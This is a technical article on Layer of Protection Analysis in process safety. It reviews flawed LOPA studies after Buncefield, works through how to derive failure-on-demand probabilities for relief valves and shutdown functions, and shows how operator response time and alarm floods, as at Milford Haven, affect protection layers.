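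This is one event in about 700,000 years. If the inspector copied the figure from the ship's documents, the second 0.001 would become 1, and the estimate would become one event in about 700 years. The study may also have counted the same protection twice, because it credited the operator's check separately from operators' monitoring of the gauge.

Company A treated its other initiating events the same way. For ethanol, the total for all initiating events was one in about 4,000 years, and the conditional modifiers reduced this to one death in almost five million years. The target was one in a million years, so the study would have met it without counting either alarm. The company concluded that its existing protection was enough, but Chambers and colleagues concluded that its initiating frequencies were too low and needed detailed checking.

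Company B's study had the opposite problem at the start and a shared part later on. It estimated almost 12 initiating events a year for a single petrol tank, nearly all of them human errors. Miscalculating the space left in the tank accounted for nine a year, or about one delivery in 21. The reviewers suspected this was too pessimistic. The company could have checked its records for the last six months, which should have shown several such mistakes if the site made nine a year.

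The study gave the tank's two alarms PFDs of 0.079 and 0.025. Both appeared to run through the same programmable controller, so they were not independent, and the IEC standard would not have allowed a PFD below 0.1 for either. On the study's figures, the frequency of a fatal explosion was about once in 100,000 years with credit for both alarms, but once in 2,600 years with credit for only the first. Because nobody had certified the second alarm's software, the consultant recommended replacing that alarm with a SIL 2 shut-off. Using more realistic values, the reviewers calculated a frequency of once in 125 years without credit for the new shut-off, which would then have to meet SIL 3. Given their doubts about the initiating events, they settled on "at least" SIL 2.

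Other studies had similar faults. At Company E, the same operator seemed to answer both alarms, and the reviewers wanted one of the two discounted. Company G counted gauge failure as an initiating event and then claimed credit for the alarms that depend on the gauge. It also reduced its risk estimate by a factor of ten for staff training, a fire alarm and emergency procedures, none of which earns credit in LOPA.

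Human error strongly influenced the results of every study. A few companies assessed it with a recognised method that adjusts a basic error rate for conditions such as time pressure, and the reviewers encouraged this. Only one of the 15 studies included a sensitivity analysis, and it varied a single input. None of the studies explained how the analysts had found their initiating events, so a reader could not tell what they had missed.

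The recommendations were better than the calculations. Eleven studies proposed a shut-off with a safety integrity level (SIL), usually one that would close the inlet valve automatically, and the reviewers considered this a good outcome given the faults they had found. Company D's calculations gave only SIL 1, but its consultant recommended SIL 2. The reviewers were not sure why, and guessed that he had allowed for uncertain data. If so, his judgement compensated for weaknesses in his calculations. Other studies with similar faults may not lead to good recommendations, because the consultants wrote these ones soon after the Buncefield explosion, for a regulator that had said it preferred automatic shut-offs.

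### Complaints from the originators

Bridges and colleagues describe many of the same faults across the chemical industry. Their most serious complaint is that analysts pick a PFD from a list, and then nobody checks that the actual device achieves that value or maintains the device well enough to do so. They would rather analysts write down why a layer deserves credit and how the plant maintains it than buy software for calculations that anyone can do by hand.

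They also think that plants overlook warnings. They consider finding any failed layer a near miss that someone should report and investigate. They would expect 20 to 100 reported near misses for every accident with losses, but estimate that the industry reports about two. The gauge on Tank 912 failed 14 times in just over three months. Supervisors did not record these near misses in the defect log, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge failed.

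Their other main complaint is that companies use LOPA for far more than the 1% to 5% of scenarios its originators had in mind. Bridges (2009) was already criticising this overuse in *Key Issues with Implementing LOPA (Layer of Protection Analysis)*. Many companies now carry out the LOPA during the hazard study itself, which interrupts the team's search for hazards and tires its members. Buncefield suggests that this is a real drawback, because the most important mistake there was a failure to imagine the explosion, and spending more time on PFDs would not have corrected it.

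An argument for using LOPA more widely is that one of its originators has found it gives more consistent decisions than the judgement of an inexperienced team. But they ask why a team that cannot judge risk without LOPA should be trusted to find the hazards.

### The objection from systems theory

Some safety researchers think the problem goes beyond poor practice. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has long argued that accidents come from inadequate control of a whole system, including its managers and suppliers. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) says that hazard studies, fault trees and standard risk assessments rest on assumptions that no longer fully cover the causes of accidents. LOPA builds on hazard studies, so the criticism applies to it too.

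Her method for investigating accidents is Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST). The investigator draws the organisation as a set of control loops. For example, a supervisor controls a valve and needs to know the level in the tank, while a manager controls how supervisors work and needs to know which equipment is failing. The investigator then looks for instructions that were missing or wrong, and for information that never reached the person who needed it.

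Elliott, who worked for the risk consultancy DNV GL, applied CAST to Buncefield. The supervisor saw a false level on the gauge, and the operations manager should have learned about the gauge from the defect log but did not. Above them, the terminal manager, the head office of the oil company Total and the board of the company that owned the site had overlapping responsibilities. The switch depended on technicians following a rule to replace the padlock after every test, but they never learned the reason for the rule. A different design would have made the rule unnecessary, and after the accident TAV added a pin that stops the lever from going below horizontal.

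The switch is the best evidence for the objection. No part of it had broken, so a database of component failures would not have covered this fault. It was also more likely to be disabled at a site like this one. The same contractor looked after the gauge and the switch, and the same managers failed to follow up faults in both. Deliveries through the terminal had grown fourfold since the late 1960s, and supervisors worked 12-hour shifts, sometimes for 84 hours a week. Staff who tolerated a gauge that stuck 14 times were probably also less likely to ask what the switch's padlock was for. But an analyst who multiplies average PFDs assumes that the gauge and the switch fail independently.

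The failures extended to the board, which met only twice a year and never scrutinised the safety report that the law required of it. Courts convicted five companies, including the site's owner, Total, the contractor and the switch's manufacturer. They had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Response to the Buncefield incident*.

### Whether audits would have caught it

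Under LOPA's rules, a layer that nobody maintains or audits gets no credit. Bridges and colleagues add that a plant's own test results override any published figure. By these rules, Buncefield was not entitled to the credit it would have claimed.

This is convincing for some of the safeguards. Anyone who counted the gauge's faults would have given it no credit as a protection layer. Testing the emergency stop button would have shown that it did nothing, and staff had already seen a bund leak.

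The fault in the switch would have been harder to catch. A technician who raised the lever would have heard the alarm and recorded a successful test, and could then have let the lever drop. An auditor reading the records would have seen that the switch passed every test. To find the fault, someone would have had to look at the lever between tests and understand what its position meant.

The rules also rely on the managers whose failings they are supposed to reveal. Buncefield had independent audits, and in 2004 the auditors warned that contractors doing high-risk work might need specialist supervision, but the site did little about it. The COMAH Competent Authority found that audits had checked whether procedures existed but not whether anyone followed them. The site might well have prevented the accident if it had followed Total's own safety manual. It would probably have neglected a requirement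 to audit each protection layer too. Most of the studies that Chambers and colleagues reviewed lacked evidence for their PFDs, even though companies had written the studies for a regulator after a disaster.

CAST does not replace the calculation, however. It explains an accident after it has happened, when it is easy to see which missing message mattered, and it gives no frequency that a depot could use to decide whether it needs SIL 1 or SIL 2. A more modest way to use the objection is to treat a LOPA result as a figure for a well-run site, and to look for evidence that the site is well run before giving credit for any safeguard. At Tank 912, this check would have ruled out credit for the gauge. An analyst who saw only the switch's test records might still have given the switch a PFD of 0.1 or 0.01, even though its probability of failure that night was 1.

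## A relief valve: where failure probabilities come from

The relief valve in the reactor example had a PFD of 0.01. An analyst gets such a number from a failure rate, a test schedule and assumptions about the people who maintain the valve. An error in any one of these can change the result tenfold.

In a typical relief valve, a spring holds a disc shut against the pressure in a vessel. When the pressure exceeds the valve's setting, it lifts the disc and the contents escape through a pipe. The valve often stays shut for years. If the disc corrodes onto its seat, the valve looks the same and the plant runs normally, so only a test or an actual overpressure reveals the fault.

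### Half the failure rate times the test interval

Suppose hidden failures occur at a constant rate of λ per year, and technicians test the valve every T years and repair any fault they find. The average PFD then takes two lines to derive:

- Chance that the valve has failed by time t after a test: about λt.
- Average of λt from t = 0 to t = T: λT/2.

With 0.02 hidden failures a year and a yearly test, the average PFD is 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.01. The chance that the valve has failed rises from zero just after a test to 0.02 just before the next, so it averages 0.01 for a demand at a random moment. If the plant tests the same valve every five years, the average PFD is 0.05.

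HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* restricts the formula to devices that face at most one demand a year and no more than two per test interval. The formula also assumes that repairs are short compared with the interval. If technicians remove the valve for a week while the plant runs without a substitute, that adds 1/52, or 0.019, to the failure probability, almost twice the contribution of hidden failures. According to GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification*, the failure rate must also be low, but for this valve the formula's result is only about 3% too high even with a five-year interval.

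### Faults that a test misses

The derivation also assumes a perfect test. In *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, Rausand and Lundteigen explain that this means test conditions match those of a real demand, the test finds every hidden fault and adds none, and repairs make the device as good as new. They call these assumptions unrealistic, though sometimes close enough. For example, testing a fire detector under real conditions would mean starting a fire, and Lundteigen and Rausand note in *Testing and Maintenance* that nobody wants to do that on an offshore platform.

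Technicians often test a relief valve on a workshop bench, where they raise the pressure until it opens. The test shows that the spring and disc work, but not that the pipe between the vessel and the valve is clear.

To allow for such gaps, Control Global's *SIS* splits the failure rate into faults that the test can find and faults that it can't. The second group persists until someone replaces or fully overhauls the device. If a yearly test finds 90% of faults and the plant replaces the valve after ten years, the calculation is:

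- Faults the test finds: 0.9 × 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.009.
- Faults the test misses: 0.1 × 0.02 × 10 ÷ 2 = 0.010.
- Average PFD: 0.019.

The missed 10% of faults therefore contribute slightly more to the PFD than the other 90%. Testing twice a year would lower the PFD only to 0.0145, because the extra test would miss the same faults. If the yearly test found just 70% of faults, the PFD would be 0.037.

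### The block valve underneath

Published failure probabilities for relief valves range from 0.00001 to 0.1, according to AIChE's copy of an example table in the 2001 textbook. That copy uses 0.01, but Bridges and colleagues recall that the table used 0.001, and that the committee for the 2015 companion volume later concluded from industry data that 0.01 was more likely. Whichever account of the table is right, the later data support about 0.01 for the valve itself.

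That figure leaves out the pipework. Many relief valves have a hand-operated block valve upstream or downstream, so that technicians can isolate the relief valve and remove it for testing. The block valve must be open whenever the relief valve is in service, and plants usually attach a seal and a tag to keep it open. Several companies shared studies of their sites during work on the 2015 volume. In these studies, the relief valve's PFD was between 0.001 and 0.02, and the chance that someone had left a block valve closed was about 0.01 to 0.04, even with the "sealed open" tag in place.

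Either fault defeats the layer. If the relief valve fails with probability 0.01 and the block valve is closed with probability 0.02, the layer's PFD is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98, or about 0.03. Two-thirds of this comes from the closed block valve, a human error that a table of relief valve failures does not include.

The committee decided that a relief valve with block valves should get a PFD of 0.1. This looks harsh beside 0.03, but the top of both ranges gives about 0.06, which rounds to 0.1 in a method that works in powers of ten. A site can claim a better figure if independent audits show that the chance of a closed block valve is below 0.005. It can also install equipment that prevents the error, such as:

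- two relief valves joined by a three-way valve that always leaves one path fully open,
- a system of captive keys that keeps the plant from starting until the path is open,
- switches that sense the position of the block valves and prevent a start if one is closed.

In the reactor example, raising the relief valve's PFD from 0.01 to 0.1 increases the residual frequency from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ per year. Any additional layer then needs a PFD ten times lower to meet the same target.

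More frequent tests would not solve this problem. Technicians close the block valve to remove the relief valve for testing, so every test is another chance to forget to reopen the block valve. If they forget after 2% of tests and nobody notices until the next one, the block valve is closed 2% of the time whether they test every month or every five years.

The boundary of a relief valve layer, meaning everything its PFD has to cover, therefore includes the pipes on both sides, the block valves and the people who operate them. For a shutdown function, it also includes the small "root" valves that connect the sensors to the vessel, and any pipe that bypasses the shut-off valve. Bridges and colleagues say new analysts find the boundary rule the hardest to learn. At Buncefield, the boundary of the high-level switch would have included its test lever and the missing padlock.

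### Two relief valves

A plant that needs a lower PFD can install two relief valves, each large enough to protect the vessel alone. Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 suggests a PFD of 0.0001. But the same sticky product can plug both valves, and a workshop can set both springs wrongly. The beta factor, β, is the share of a device's failures that come from a cause that also disables its twin. If β is 0.1:

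- Both valves fail from a shared cause: 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.
- Both fail separately: (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.00008.
- PFD of the pair: about 0.001.

The second valve thus reduces the risk tenfold instead of a hundredfold. Bridges and colleagues give the same 0.001 for two full-size relief valves. Under this simple model a third valve would hardly help, since the shared cause would disable it too, but reducing β to 0.02 would lower the PFD to about 0.0003. Analysts often take β from generic tables, but *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) offers values based on operating experience, along with checklists for particular kinds of equipment.

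Even without a shared cause of failure, 0.0001 is slightly too low if technicians test both valves on the same day, because both valves' failure probabilities then peak together, just before the next test. Averaging (λt)² over the year gives λ²T²/3, or 0.00013, which is a third more than the product of the averages. If they test the valves six months apart, the average is about 0.00008. The same effect applies to different layers tested together during a plant's annual shutdown. With three such layers, the true figure is twice the product of the averages.

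Human error can make the pair much less reliable. *SIL-3, SIL-2, and Unicorns* (Dowell, Massello and colleagues, 2019) estimates that someone who makes a mistake on one device has about an even chance of repeating it on an identical one immediately afterwards. If each relief valve has its own block valve, and a technician leaves the first closed 2% of the time, both are closed about 1% of the time. This raises the pair's PFD from 0.001 to about 0.011. If technicians service the valves on separate occasions, with nothing to prompt the same mistake, the paper estimates the chance of repeating it at between 1 in 20 and 1 in 90. Both block valves would then be closed at most 0.1% of the time.

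American aviation rules require airlines to stagger maintenance in this way on twin-engine aircraft that fly far from an airport. Most plants that Dowell and colleagues visit do not stagger maintenance, citing the cost of sending staff out twice.

### What a clean record is worth

A record with no failures is strong evidence of a low PFD only if it covers many demands. Plant staff often cite such records to argue that their valves are better than the published figures. If the true PFD is p, the chance of no failures in n independent demands is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper bound on p of about 3/n at 95% confidence. Thirty demands without a failure therefore show only that the PFD is probably below 0.1, and a claim of 0.01 needs about 300. A single failure in 300 demands raises the bound to about 0.016.

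There may be fewer than 300 demands on one relief valve in the life of a plant, so sites rely on tests and pool the results. Testing 60 similar valves once a year gives 300 results in five years. But the valves must be similar. A valve that handles clean gas is far more reliable than one that handles acid, so 300 good results from clean-gas valves are weak evidence that an acid valve will work.

Tests also differ from random demands because technicians test a valve at the end of the interval, when the chance that it has failed is λT instead of the average of λT/2. If all faults built up steadily, 150 clean tests would be enough to support an average PFD of 0.01. But some relief devices are unable to work from the day they enter service, and Dowell and colleagues cite studies from 2007 to 2009 that put the chance of this at 0.01 to 0.02. An analyst cannot halve the failure probability estimated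 from tests for these faults, and they could alone bring the PFD to 0.01.

The 3/n bound also assumes that every demand has the same chance of failure, regardless of the demands before it. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* applies this model to software, which doesn't corrode between tests. It contrasts the model with IEC's average PFD, which mainly suits hardware that people test and repair.

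A similar bound applies to failure rates. Bridges and colleagues describe plants that claim unusually reliable control loops from perhaps 20 years of operation. Even with no failures in 20 years, the upper bound is 3/20, or 0.15 failures a year. This is higher than the 0.1 that analysts commonly assume, so the record would not establish even that figure. The plants may also not have counted failures of some parts of the loop, or faults that someone corrected before they caused trouble.

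By the same bound, the committee's condition for block valves is demanding. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of a closed block valve is below 0.005, auditors would have to make about 600 independent checks without finding one closed.

### Combining published and site data

Most sites have too few test results to rely on alone, while generic databases average over plants with different fluids and maintenance. Databases may also differ in what they count as a failure. For example, a relief valve that opens slightly above its set pressure can fail a workshop's acceptance test and still protect the vessel. IChemE has issued guidance on which relief device failures to count, so that companies can compare their data.

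Failure probabilities can also be predicted from the failure rates of a valve's parts. The consultancy exida made such a prediction for a relief valve failing to open, and its *Results of Statistical Analysis of Pressure Relief Valve Proof Test Data* reports that three independent sets of data supported it. This is useful evidence about the valve itself, but it does not cover how often a plant's staff leave a block valve closed.

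Bayesian updating combines a generic figure with a site's own record. The analyst decides how many demands the generic figure is worth and adds the site's results to them. Suppose a generic PFD of 0.01 counts as one failure in 100 demands. This roughly matches a belief that the true value probably lies between 0.0005 and 0.03. The updated PFD is then:

(1 + failures at the site) ÷ (100 + demands at the site)

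| Site record | PFD from site data alone | Updated PFD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 failures in 50 demands | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 failures in 50 demands | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 10 failures in 500 demands | 0.02 | 0.018 |

A short clean record lowers the estimate a little, and a long record largely replaces the generic figure. The weight given to the generic figure matters most for records of intermediate length. If the analyst had treated the generic figure as ten failures in 1,000 demands, two failures in 50 would have raised the PFD only to 0.011.

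The method can also underestimate the failure probability of a bad valve. If a valve fails all three of its tests, the formula gives 4/103, or about 0.04. That would be a reasonable estimate for a typical valve in its class, but three failures in three tests are strong evidence that this valve isn't typical, so it should get no credit as a safeguard.

Data on human error are much weaker. Bridges and Dowell's consultancy, Process Improvement Institute, reports that the best plants make about one error per 100 procedural steps, but says it had found no plant with actual data on its error rates. Dowell and colleagues later cite one site that did collect such data, the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina. Its staff miscalibrated instruments with a probability of 0.007 and failed to restore equipment after maintenance with a probability of 0.0051. Dowell and colleagues consider the site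 excellent at controlling the causes of error. They use 0.02 as an average for the sites they visit and 0.2 as the worst case, when staff are exhausted or under extreme stress.

### Whether the PFD of a shutdown function should include human error

These error rates are central to a long dispute about shutdown functions. IEC requires plants to control human error through training, procedures and reviews, but the usual calculation of a function's PFD includes only hardware failures. IEC groups human errors with other systematic failures, such as design mistakes. Its reason, quoted by Dowell and colleagues, is that such factors "cannot be accurately quantified".

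Dowell and colleagues reply that the errors are too large to leave out. In 2008, staff at a chemical plant in Institute, West Virginia, bypassed a shutdown function to make a start-up easier. A vessel overheated and exploded, killing two people. Even perfect sensors and valves would not have helped while the function was bypassed.

Their main example is a function that stops a compressor when the liquid level in a vessel gets too high. It has three level sensors, and any two can trip it. The hardware has a PFD of 0.008, which is just within SIL 2. They add human errors at their average rate of 0.02, and assume that staff will notice if one sensor disagrees with the others:

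| Cause of failure | One technician services all sensors together | Different shifts service the sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| All three root valves left closed | 0.0077 | 0.00016 |
| All three sensors miscalibrated | 0.0077 | 0.00016 |
| Whole function left in bypass | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Relay left in bypass | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Total PFD | 0.063 | 0.048 |

In both cases the function achieves only SIL 1. Staggered maintenance nearly eliminates the sensor errors, but the two bypasses remain. Dowell and colleagues therefore suggest removing the bypasses where possible, or designing a start-up bypass that resets itself.

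IEC's concern about the data is reasonable. The probability of 0.02 is a consultancy's average for the plants it has visited, and the paper's range for human error runs from 0.0051 to 0.2, a factor of 40. A precise PFD based on such figures could mislead, and a plant might put its effort into defending the number instead of improving its procedures. But a calculation that omits human error effectively sets its probability to zero. The conclusion also holds at a much lower error rate. With Savannah River's 0.0051 for each bypass and no sensor errors, the PFD is still about 0.018, which is SIL 1.

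The two sides agree on more than the dispute suggests. In 2002 the International Society of Automation (ISA) published a method that included systematic failures. It multiplied their rate by half the test interval, as it did for hardware failures. ISA dropped the term in its 2015 version. Dowell and colleagues think this was right, because more frequent tests do not make people less likely to forget a bypass. They want a separate term for systematic failures that does not depend on the test interval.

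CCPS has moved partly towards their position. In *Impact of “Guidelines for Independent Protection Layers and Initiating Events”*, Chastain, Bridges and Murphy (2012) said that the new CCPS guidelines would count errors in maintenance and testing, especially for layers with a PFD below 0.1. Bridges and colleagues complain that the published book still does not correct the boundary of a shutdown function. The critics restated their case in a journal article (Dowell, Bridges and colleagues, 2022) and again in *Human Error Limits Sil Rating* (2024).

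Adding human error to each PFD makes the layers less independent, because the same crew often maintains several of them. Suppose a vessel has the relief valve, with a PFD of 0.03, and the shutdown function, with a PFD of 0.063. Multiplying these gives 0.0019. But two-thirds of the first figure and almost nine-tenths of the second come from maintenance mistakes. If a tired crew that leaves the block valve closed has an even chance of also leaving the shutdown function in bypass, both layers fail together on at least 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 of demands, about five times the calculated figure.

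## Alarms and operators: when a layer responds too late

An electrical storm hit the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven, in Wales, on the morning of 24 July 1994. About five hours later, a pipe broke and released 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons, which exploded. The operators had received plenty of alarms but did not stop the accident in time. A PFD calculated from failure rates and tests, like the relief valve's, leaves out this kind of failure, in which a layer is in working order but acts too late.

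### 275 alarms in eleven minutes

Lightning started a fire that shut down the unit feeding the refinery's cracking plant. By the end of the morning, the plant's only unit still running was the fluidised catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a control valve there was shut while the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing into a vessel with a closed outlet. When the vessel was full, the liquid escaped through the pressure relief system into the line to the flare, which burns off waste gas. The flare system was not designed for this, and the outlet pipe of one of its drums failed.

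According to HSE's full 1997 investigation report, two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion. If each alarm took five seconds to read and acknowledge, they would have needed eleven and a half minutes to get through them all, with no time left to work out why the alarms were sounding.

The operators could still have shut the unit down, and HSE says someone should have done so instead of trying to keep it running. But the screens gave no overview of the process and showed one important valve in the wrong position. Five hours would have been ample time to shut down if the operators had known they needed to.

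### Where the minutes go

Two times decide whether a layer acts soon enough. The available time runs from the demand to the point after which nobody can prevent the harm. The response time is how long the layer needs to detect the problem, decide and act, including the time the action takes to have an effect. (Where the harm grows while the response is under way, as in a gas leak, there is no single deadline.)

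The 2009 guidance on fuel storage from the Health and Safety Executive divides an operator's response into observing, diagnosing, planning and acting. It also tells sites to allow for the delay before the flow stops. It names several things that can slow each stage:

| Stage | What has to happen | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The operator notices the alarm | Other alarms hide it, or the control room is empty |
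| Diagnosis | The operator works out what is wrong | The fault is unfamiliar, or there are two faults at once |
| Decision | The operator chooses what to do | A supervisor has to agree, or the operator fears criticism for stopping work |
| Action | Someone reaches the right valve and closes it | Radio calls, protective clothing, a long walk |
| Lag | The flow stops | The valve closes slowly to avoid a pressure surge in the pipeline |

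An eight-minute response might consist of one minute to notice the alarm, two to diagnose the fault, one to decide what to do, three to reach and close the valve, and one for the flow to stop. An analyst who counts only the time to reach and close the valve would estimate three minutes.

The Health and Safety Executive warns that LOPA teams often find the right response obvious and so assume that it takes very little time. The team already knows which scenario it is discussing, but the operator has to work out what is happening. On a well-run site, even an experienced operator may never have heard that particular alarm before, and may respond more slowly as a result unless the site holds drills.

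At Milford Haven, the number of alarms slowed detection, the screens and the false valve position reading slowed diagnosis, and the attempt to keep the unit running delayed the decision.

### Published minimum times

The American Petroleum Institute's standard on tank overfills, API 2350, sets minimum response times. Process Worldwide's *Reducing the risk of overfills* describes the response time in its fifth edition as the time to detect that the liquid has reached a set level, sound an alarm and stop filling. A site should work this out for each tank. If it has not, Inspenet, an industry website, gives the defaults as follows:

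| Tank category | Default minimum response time |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60 minutes |
| 1 | 45 minutes |
| 2 | 30 minutes |
| 3 | 15 minutes |

A site that does its own calculation may end up with a far smaller margin. *Tank Overfill ‘Levels of Concern’ and Recommended Actions*, written by the instrument maker Magnetrol and published in Processing Magazine, gives the lower limit as five minutes of filling or 75 millimetres of height, whichever is greater. A smaller margin can give the site much more usable tank space, and an optimistic calculation increases that gain.

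British guidance has no such table. The Health and Safety Executive tells sites to walk through the task with their operators to find the minimum time, then add an allowance for uncertainty, hesitation and communication problems. It does not specify the size of the allowance or how far the available time should exceed the response time. It asks for the worst combination of filling rate and time to stop the flow. The tank that fills fastest is not always the worst case, because operators may be able to close its valve from the control room but have to walk a long way to stop the flow to a slower-filling tank.

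An ordinary alarm gets a PFD of 0.1 at best, however much time the operator has, and the guidance allows for a higher PFD if the operator is likely to be under time pressure. A site that wants a PFD below 0.1, such as the 0.017 for the float-switch alarm on tank A, has to meet the IEC standard and have a specialist assess all four steps of the response. The site cannot claim SIL 2 or better for any function that includes an operator.

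None of this tells an analyst how much higher the PFD should be when time is short.

### Adding lateness to the PFD

A layer fails if it is unavailable, or if it works but takes longer than the available time. For an operator, "unavailable" includes missing the alarm altogether or doing the wrong thing. If u is the probability of that, then:

PFD = u + (1 − u) × P(response time > available time)

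Suppose a tank operator makes such an error on one alarm in ten. The other responses are correct, and half of them take less than eight minutes. A few responses usually take far longer than the rest, so a lognormal distribution (one in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve) is a reasonable choice. If the logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.6, about two-thirds of the correct responses take between 4.4 and 14.6 minutes. These inputs are illustrative, and a real site would have to measure its own.

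With 20 minutes available, the calculation is:

- Distance of the deadline from the median, in standard deviations: ln(20 ÷ 8) ÷ 0.6 = 1.53.
- Chance that a correct response comes too late: 0.063.
- PFD: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.063 = 0.16.

The same steps for other available times give:

| Available time | Chance that a correct response is too late | PFD |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 10 minutes | 0.35 | 0.42 |
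| 20 minutes | 0.063 | 0.16 |
| 30 minutes | 0.014 | 0.11 |
| 40 minutes | 0.004 | 0.10 |

When an operator has ten minutes to respond to an alarm, late responses account for most of the probability of failure on demand (PFD), and an analyst who enters the usual 0.1 underestimates the risk about fourfold. That value is fine when the operator has 40 minutes, because lateness then adds little to the PFD.

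The mean response time in this example is 9.6 minutes, so analysts who check only whether the average operator can respond within ten minutes will conclude that the layer works and miss the late responses. The site needs about 21 minutes to keep late responses below 5%, and 32 minutes, four times the median, to keep them below 1%. These times depend heavily on the spread. If training and a clear procedure cut the standard deviation from 0.6 to 0.3 without changing the median, 16 minutes would be enough for the 1% target.

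The correction can also count shortage of time twice. The Health and Safety Executive points out that shortage of time is one of the main factors in HEART, a common method for estimating human error. If a specialist has already raised u because the operator will be rushed, adding the second term counts that effect again. Analysts should therefore estimate u for an operator who has plenty of time.

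### Layers that compete for the same minutes

Suppose the tank has a second operator with a separate alarm and a separate valve, and that this operator has the same error rate and the same spread of response times as the first. The two share no equipment and do not influence each other's mistakes, so a LOPA would count two independent layers. But how much the second one is worth depends on when it starts. With 20 minutes from the first alarm to the overflow:

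| Arrangement | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|
| Ordinary LOPA, 0.1 for each and no allowance for time | 0.01 |
| Both start at the first alarm | 0.025 |
| The second starts after 10 minutes, while the first carries on | 0.066 |
| The second starts after 10 minutes, and the first gives up | 0.18 |

In the last row, each operator has only ten minutes and a PFD of 0.42. Together they do slightly worse than a single operator with the full 20 minutes, who has a PFD of 0.16. Adding the second layer has made the tank less safe, even though the risk calculated by LOPA has fallen tenfold.

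This kind of handover is common because the second layer is often a fallback. An operator tries the usual valve, waits to see whether the level stops rising, and sends a colleague to another valve only if it doesn't. The wait leaves less time for the second layer to work. An analyst can account for this by using each layer's PFD for the time that remains when that layer starts.

Layers can also compete for operators' attention. An alarm flood, in which alarms arrive faster than anyone can deal with them, slows every response that depends on the people in the control room. If a flood doubles the tank operators' response times, this has the same effect as halving the available time, so with 20 minutes available, each operator's PFD rises from 0.16 to 0.42. If two operators start at once and neither delays the other, the flood still raises the chance that both fail from 0.025 to 0.18, a factor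 of seven, because it slows them both.

How often this happens depends on the initiating event. A miscalculated delivery on a quiet night sets off one or two alarms. A power cut or a lightning strike upsets many parts of the plant at once, so the operator has to respond during a flood of alarms. An analyst who uses the same operator PFD for both scenarios assumes that the initiating event doesn't change the layer's reliability, which was clearly false for the storm at Milford Haven.

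In *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, Chambers (2016) told a meeting of human-factors specialists that HSE would not accept credit for an operator who has other demands on their time, or who stops the process with a device that belongs to another layer. Applied literally, the first condition would rule out almost every control-room operator, since nearly all have other work. A more practical test is whether the operator could drop that work in the scenario under study. They often could if a single tank were overfilling, but in a plant-wide upset the other work may be just as urgent.

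An automatic trip is unaffected by other alarms, which can distract an operator, and its response time varies much less than a person's. Its valve still takes time to close, and a trip set too close to the top of the tank may not leave enough time for that.

### How alarm levels and fill rate fix the available time

For a tank, the available time follows from three quantities:

available time = (overfill level − alarm level) × area of the tank ÷ fill rate

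The Health and Safety Executive works through several tanks in this way. The first is a fixed-roof tank 20 metres high that holds 10,000 cubic metres, or 500 per metre of height. At the maximum fill rate of 1,200 cubic metres an hour, the level rises 4 centimetres a minute. An automatic trip needs two minutes to stop the flow, so it has to act 8 centimetres below the top, at 19.92 metres. The site claims five minutes for the operator to respond to the high-level alarm, so that alarm has to be another 20 centimetres lower, at 19.72 metres.

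With these settings, the operator has five minutes before the level reaches the trip, and the trip still has its own two minutes if the operator fails. Those two minutes are tight because they must also be enough for someone in the control room to close a second valve if the trip fails. The justification given in the example is that the site designed the second valve for such an emergency and put its control within easy reach. Without an arrangement like that, nobody could count on a person to notice a failed trip and correct it in under two minutes.

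Another tank in the guidance has a floating roof and no automatic trip. The company timed its operators in emergency exercises and adopted a cautious figure of ten minutes for all its tanks. At this tank's maximum fill rate, ten minutes corresponds to about 0.4 metres:

| Level | Height above the base |
|---|---|
| Overfill, where the roof or its seal would suffer damage | 20.4 m |
| Second, independent alarm | 20.0 m |
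| First alarm, from the tank gauge | 19.6 m |
| Normal fill level | 19.2 m |

Each step has its own ten minutes, so a failed response to the first alarm does not reduce the time to respond to the second. This requires keeping the 1.2 metres between the normal level and the overfill level empty, which gives up 540 cubic metres of storage, about 6% of what the tank could otherwise hold. A commercial manager will notice the lost capacity every day, but will see the benefit only when something goes wrong.

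Late responses will be rare if ten minutes is longer than nearly all the response times in the exercises, but common if it is close to their average. With ten minutes to respond, the illustrative operator, whose median response time is eight minutes, has a PFD of 0.42 at each alarm. To keep that operator's late responses below 1%, the alarm on the first tank would have to sound 1.3 metres below the level it protects, instead of 0.2 metres.

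The formula also shows why alarm levels have to be set for the fastest possible filling rate. If the flow rose unnoticed by almost two-thirds, as it did at Tank 912, the operator would have about six minutes to respond to an alarm instead of ten. The illustrative operator's PFD would then rise from 0.42 to 0.71, even though no equipment had failed and the operator was no slower.

Lowering an alarm gives operators more time to respond, but the normal fill level may have to be lowered too. The Health and Safety Executive wants enough distance between the normal fill level and the first alarm to prevent false alarms from surges in the liquid or thermal expansion. If a site lowers the alarm but not the normal fill level, the alarm will sound during ordinary deliveries. Operators may then start using it as the signal to stop filling, which the guidance forbids. The alarm would no longer warn of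 a failure, and the site would lose that layer of protection.

### Measuring response times

A site needs three kinds of timing data to estimate how late a response may be. Drills show how long people take to operate the valve after an alarm. Alarm logs record when real alarms sounded and, if the control system also records valve movements, when the operators acted. Valve closure tests show how long the flow continues after the command, provided they time the closure and do not only check that the valve closes.

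Drills, alarm logs and valve tests each have their own bias. Operators in a drill usually know that something is about to happen and that there is a right answer, so they respond faster than they would at four in the morning. In a log, the time at which an operator acknowledged an alarm may be a poor measure of the response, since people acknowledge alarms during an alarm flood to silence them. The log also has no response time for alarms that nobody acted on, and an analyst who leaves those out will overestimate the operators' speed and reliability. Valve tests on an idle line can miss delays that occur at full flow.

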